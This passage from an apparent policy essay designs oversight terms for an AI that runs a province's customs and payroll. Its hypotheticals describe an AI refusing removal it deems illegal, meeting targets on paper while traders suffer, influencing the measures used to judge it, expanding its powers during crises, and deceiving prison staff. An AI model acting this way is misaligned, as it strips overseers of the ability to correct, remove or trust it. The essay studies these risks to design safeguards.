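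Under this solution, the treasurer's authority continues by default, so a treasurer who enjoys controlling customs has an incentive to prolong the deadlock, as do the treasurer's political allies. Giving the treasurer an end date as well would bring back the risk of unpaid wages. In this example, the risk that a human caretaker stays too long is acceptable partly because the courts can prosecute a treasurer.

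Abrupt revocation is harder in the middle of a task. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which concerns AI agents that act through people's online accounts, recommends that revocation cancel the agent's credentials and stop its pending actions without closing the underlying account. The province would similarly keep its bank accounts and staff register in its own name. If the assembly dismissed the AI halfway through payday, the caretakers would also need an up-to-date list of who had already received their wages, or they might pay 20,000 people twice, at a cost of $6 million. The auditors therefore receive a copy of the records every hour.

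An assembly that can remove the AI without giving a reason might do so for a bad one, perhaps because its members profit from smuggling that the system has detected. Requiring a good reason would not solve this, since someone would have to judge the reason, and the AI might stay in office during the dispute. Voters could at least see from the audit body's published figures what changed after the removal.

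*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) proposes that AI agents in government should refuse illegal orders, as human civil servants sometimes do. In the province, this could stop a governor from cutting off wages in a rival's district. But the system might also refuse to stop if it concluded that the vote to remove it was illegal, for instance because too few members were present. In the example, the AI must therefore stop first, and a court decides afterwards whether the vote was valid.

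### Targets met on paper

Suppose the AI's target is to clear at least half of all consignments within 24 hours. It could meet this target by clearing 60 of every 100 in four hours and holding the other 40 for ten days, while many traders face ruin. A second indicator, such as the share of goods that wait more than five days, would reveal the delays, but a capable system could then find another gap in the indicators. The risk is greater if training has taught the system to please whoever grades its work.

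The auditors can respond by choosing one extra measure each quarter and announcing it only after the quarter ends. They can also interview traders who have stopped using the border and so no longer appear in customs records. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, suggests that in especially risky cases, breaking any required safeguard should cancel the legislature's approval. If the province adopted this rule, hiding records from the auditors would end the mandate even if every target had been met.

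These measures depend on the auditors being able to understand what they find. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers an AI authority far more capable than its overseers, with a limited mandate, periodic renewal and human powers to override it. Such a system could anticipate and influence the measures used to judge it. It might also be alone in being able to tell whether they still captured what people cared about. Rost concludes that several checks would then fail together, because they all depend on people's ability to evaluate the system independently. The terms in the example are more plausible for a system whose individual decisions a trained customs officer can still check.

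### An emergency extension

Suppose fighting resumes in month 23 and the assembly cannot meet. Staff have to take over during a war if the AI's authority lapses, but if the five officials can extend it freely, each new emergency becomes a reason to keep it.

Rost describes how crises can expand an AI system's powers. People let it act outside its mandate because it is effective, and approve its actions afterwards because they worked. The Roman Republic limited this risk by appointing dictators for at most six months. In 458 BC Cincinnatus resigned after 16 days, once the military crisis was over. But dictators also had reputations to protect and faced consequences for staying on, and these pressures don't apply to an AI system in the same way.

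In the example, the officials may extend the mandate once, for 60 days, with no new powers. During the extension, the AI continues to hand over any task already due for return, and staff still practise working without the AI if they can do so safely. A longer extension requires a vote by the assembly and counts towards the 12-month limit.

Sunset clauses sometimes end controversial powers. The US Sedition Act of 1798, which made it a crime to publish certain criticisms of the government, expired on schedule in March 1801, as Prospect's *Coronavirus and parliament* recounts. Their record during emergencies is less reassuring. Frost wrote in *Sunset clauses*, during the Covid-19 pandemic, that attention to such clauses had not produced the desired results. *Sunset clauses and post-legislative scrutiny*, from WFD, a British foundation that supports democracy abroad, treats the quality of reviews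 as central to whether sunset clauses work.

*The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* finds more value in the deadline itself, arguing that the expiry of Section 702, an American surveillance power, forced the executive branch into a real public debate about renewing it. That benefit depends on a legislature that can meet and debate, which a province at war may not have. A determined assembly could also repeal the limit on extensions, just as the Security Council can override its own benchmarks. An absolute limit would prevent that, but might remove the AI when people needed it most.

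### Staff who can no longer do the work

If a fifth of the 150 staff left each year and nobody replaced them, 96 would remain after two years. The remaining staff could also gradually lose skills, which a headcount would not measure. With five days of practice each quarter, they may remember how to run an ordinary payday but not how to settle a disputed tariff or close the annual accounts. Practice weeks therefore have to include rare cases that the auditors choose.

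*When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) makes a broader argument about what people lose when they repeatedly rely on AI. A country whose citizens could no longer understand, criticise or replace their representatives would be a democracy in name only. Similarly, staff who can process a form but cannot explain why a duty is wrong would be poor judges of the AI, even if they passed every practice week.

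A failed practice week is evidence that the province depends too much on the AI, but supporters of an extension will cite it as proof that the AI must stay. Under the terms, a failure doubles the practice days in the next quarter and prevents any increase in the AI's powers. Staff may still not regain the skills in time, and at month 24 the assembly could have to choose between keeping a system it had promised to remove and relying on staff who are not ready. Starting training earlier would help more than adding another clause to the terms.

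### Should anyone grant such a mandate?

Some people would reject the whole design. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* requires a human decision-maker in matters of rights and coercion, and customs and payroll often come close to both, since holding up food or failing to pay a nurse can do serious harm even without a seizure or a dismissal. People harmed by an AI official may also have nobody to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine an AI prison warden that deceives staff into withholding a prisoner's medicine. Under current American law, the prisoner might be unable to seek the compensation available to a human warden's victim. The province could reduce this problem by making itself and the mission liable for the AI's decisions, but it could not make the system personally answerable.

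O'Keefe and colleagues take no firm position on when a general ban on government use of AI agents would be right. They doubt that it would be wise, because citizens would miss out on better services and governments may need trusted AI systems to supervise other AI systems. They also expect competition between states to push governments towards AI. The concern about services applies directly to the province, where late wages could help restart a war. The other two reasons have little bearing on who should run its customs.

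Others would object that strict terms waste a competent administrator. If the AI collects an extra $18 million a year, removing it on schedule could cost the province far more than the $2.2 million spent on safeguards. Financially, keeping it for another year would be worthwhile unless that added more than $18 million in expected harm. A 10 percent chance of losing a year's customs revenue would cancel the gain. Nobody could estimate that chance with much confidence after only two years, and the revenue figure leaves out the value of people's ability to choose who governs them.

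The province could keep much of the benefit by using the software in an advisory role after month 24, with the 150 trained staff checking its recommendations.

That staffing requirement is hardest to meet where an AI administrator would be most useful, since a province that already had 150 capable customs and payroll officers might manage without one. A province with no such officers could not safely remove the AI once it was in place. It would be safer to start with the AI running one border post and paying a few thousand wages, and to let its authority grow no faster than the number of people able to replace it.
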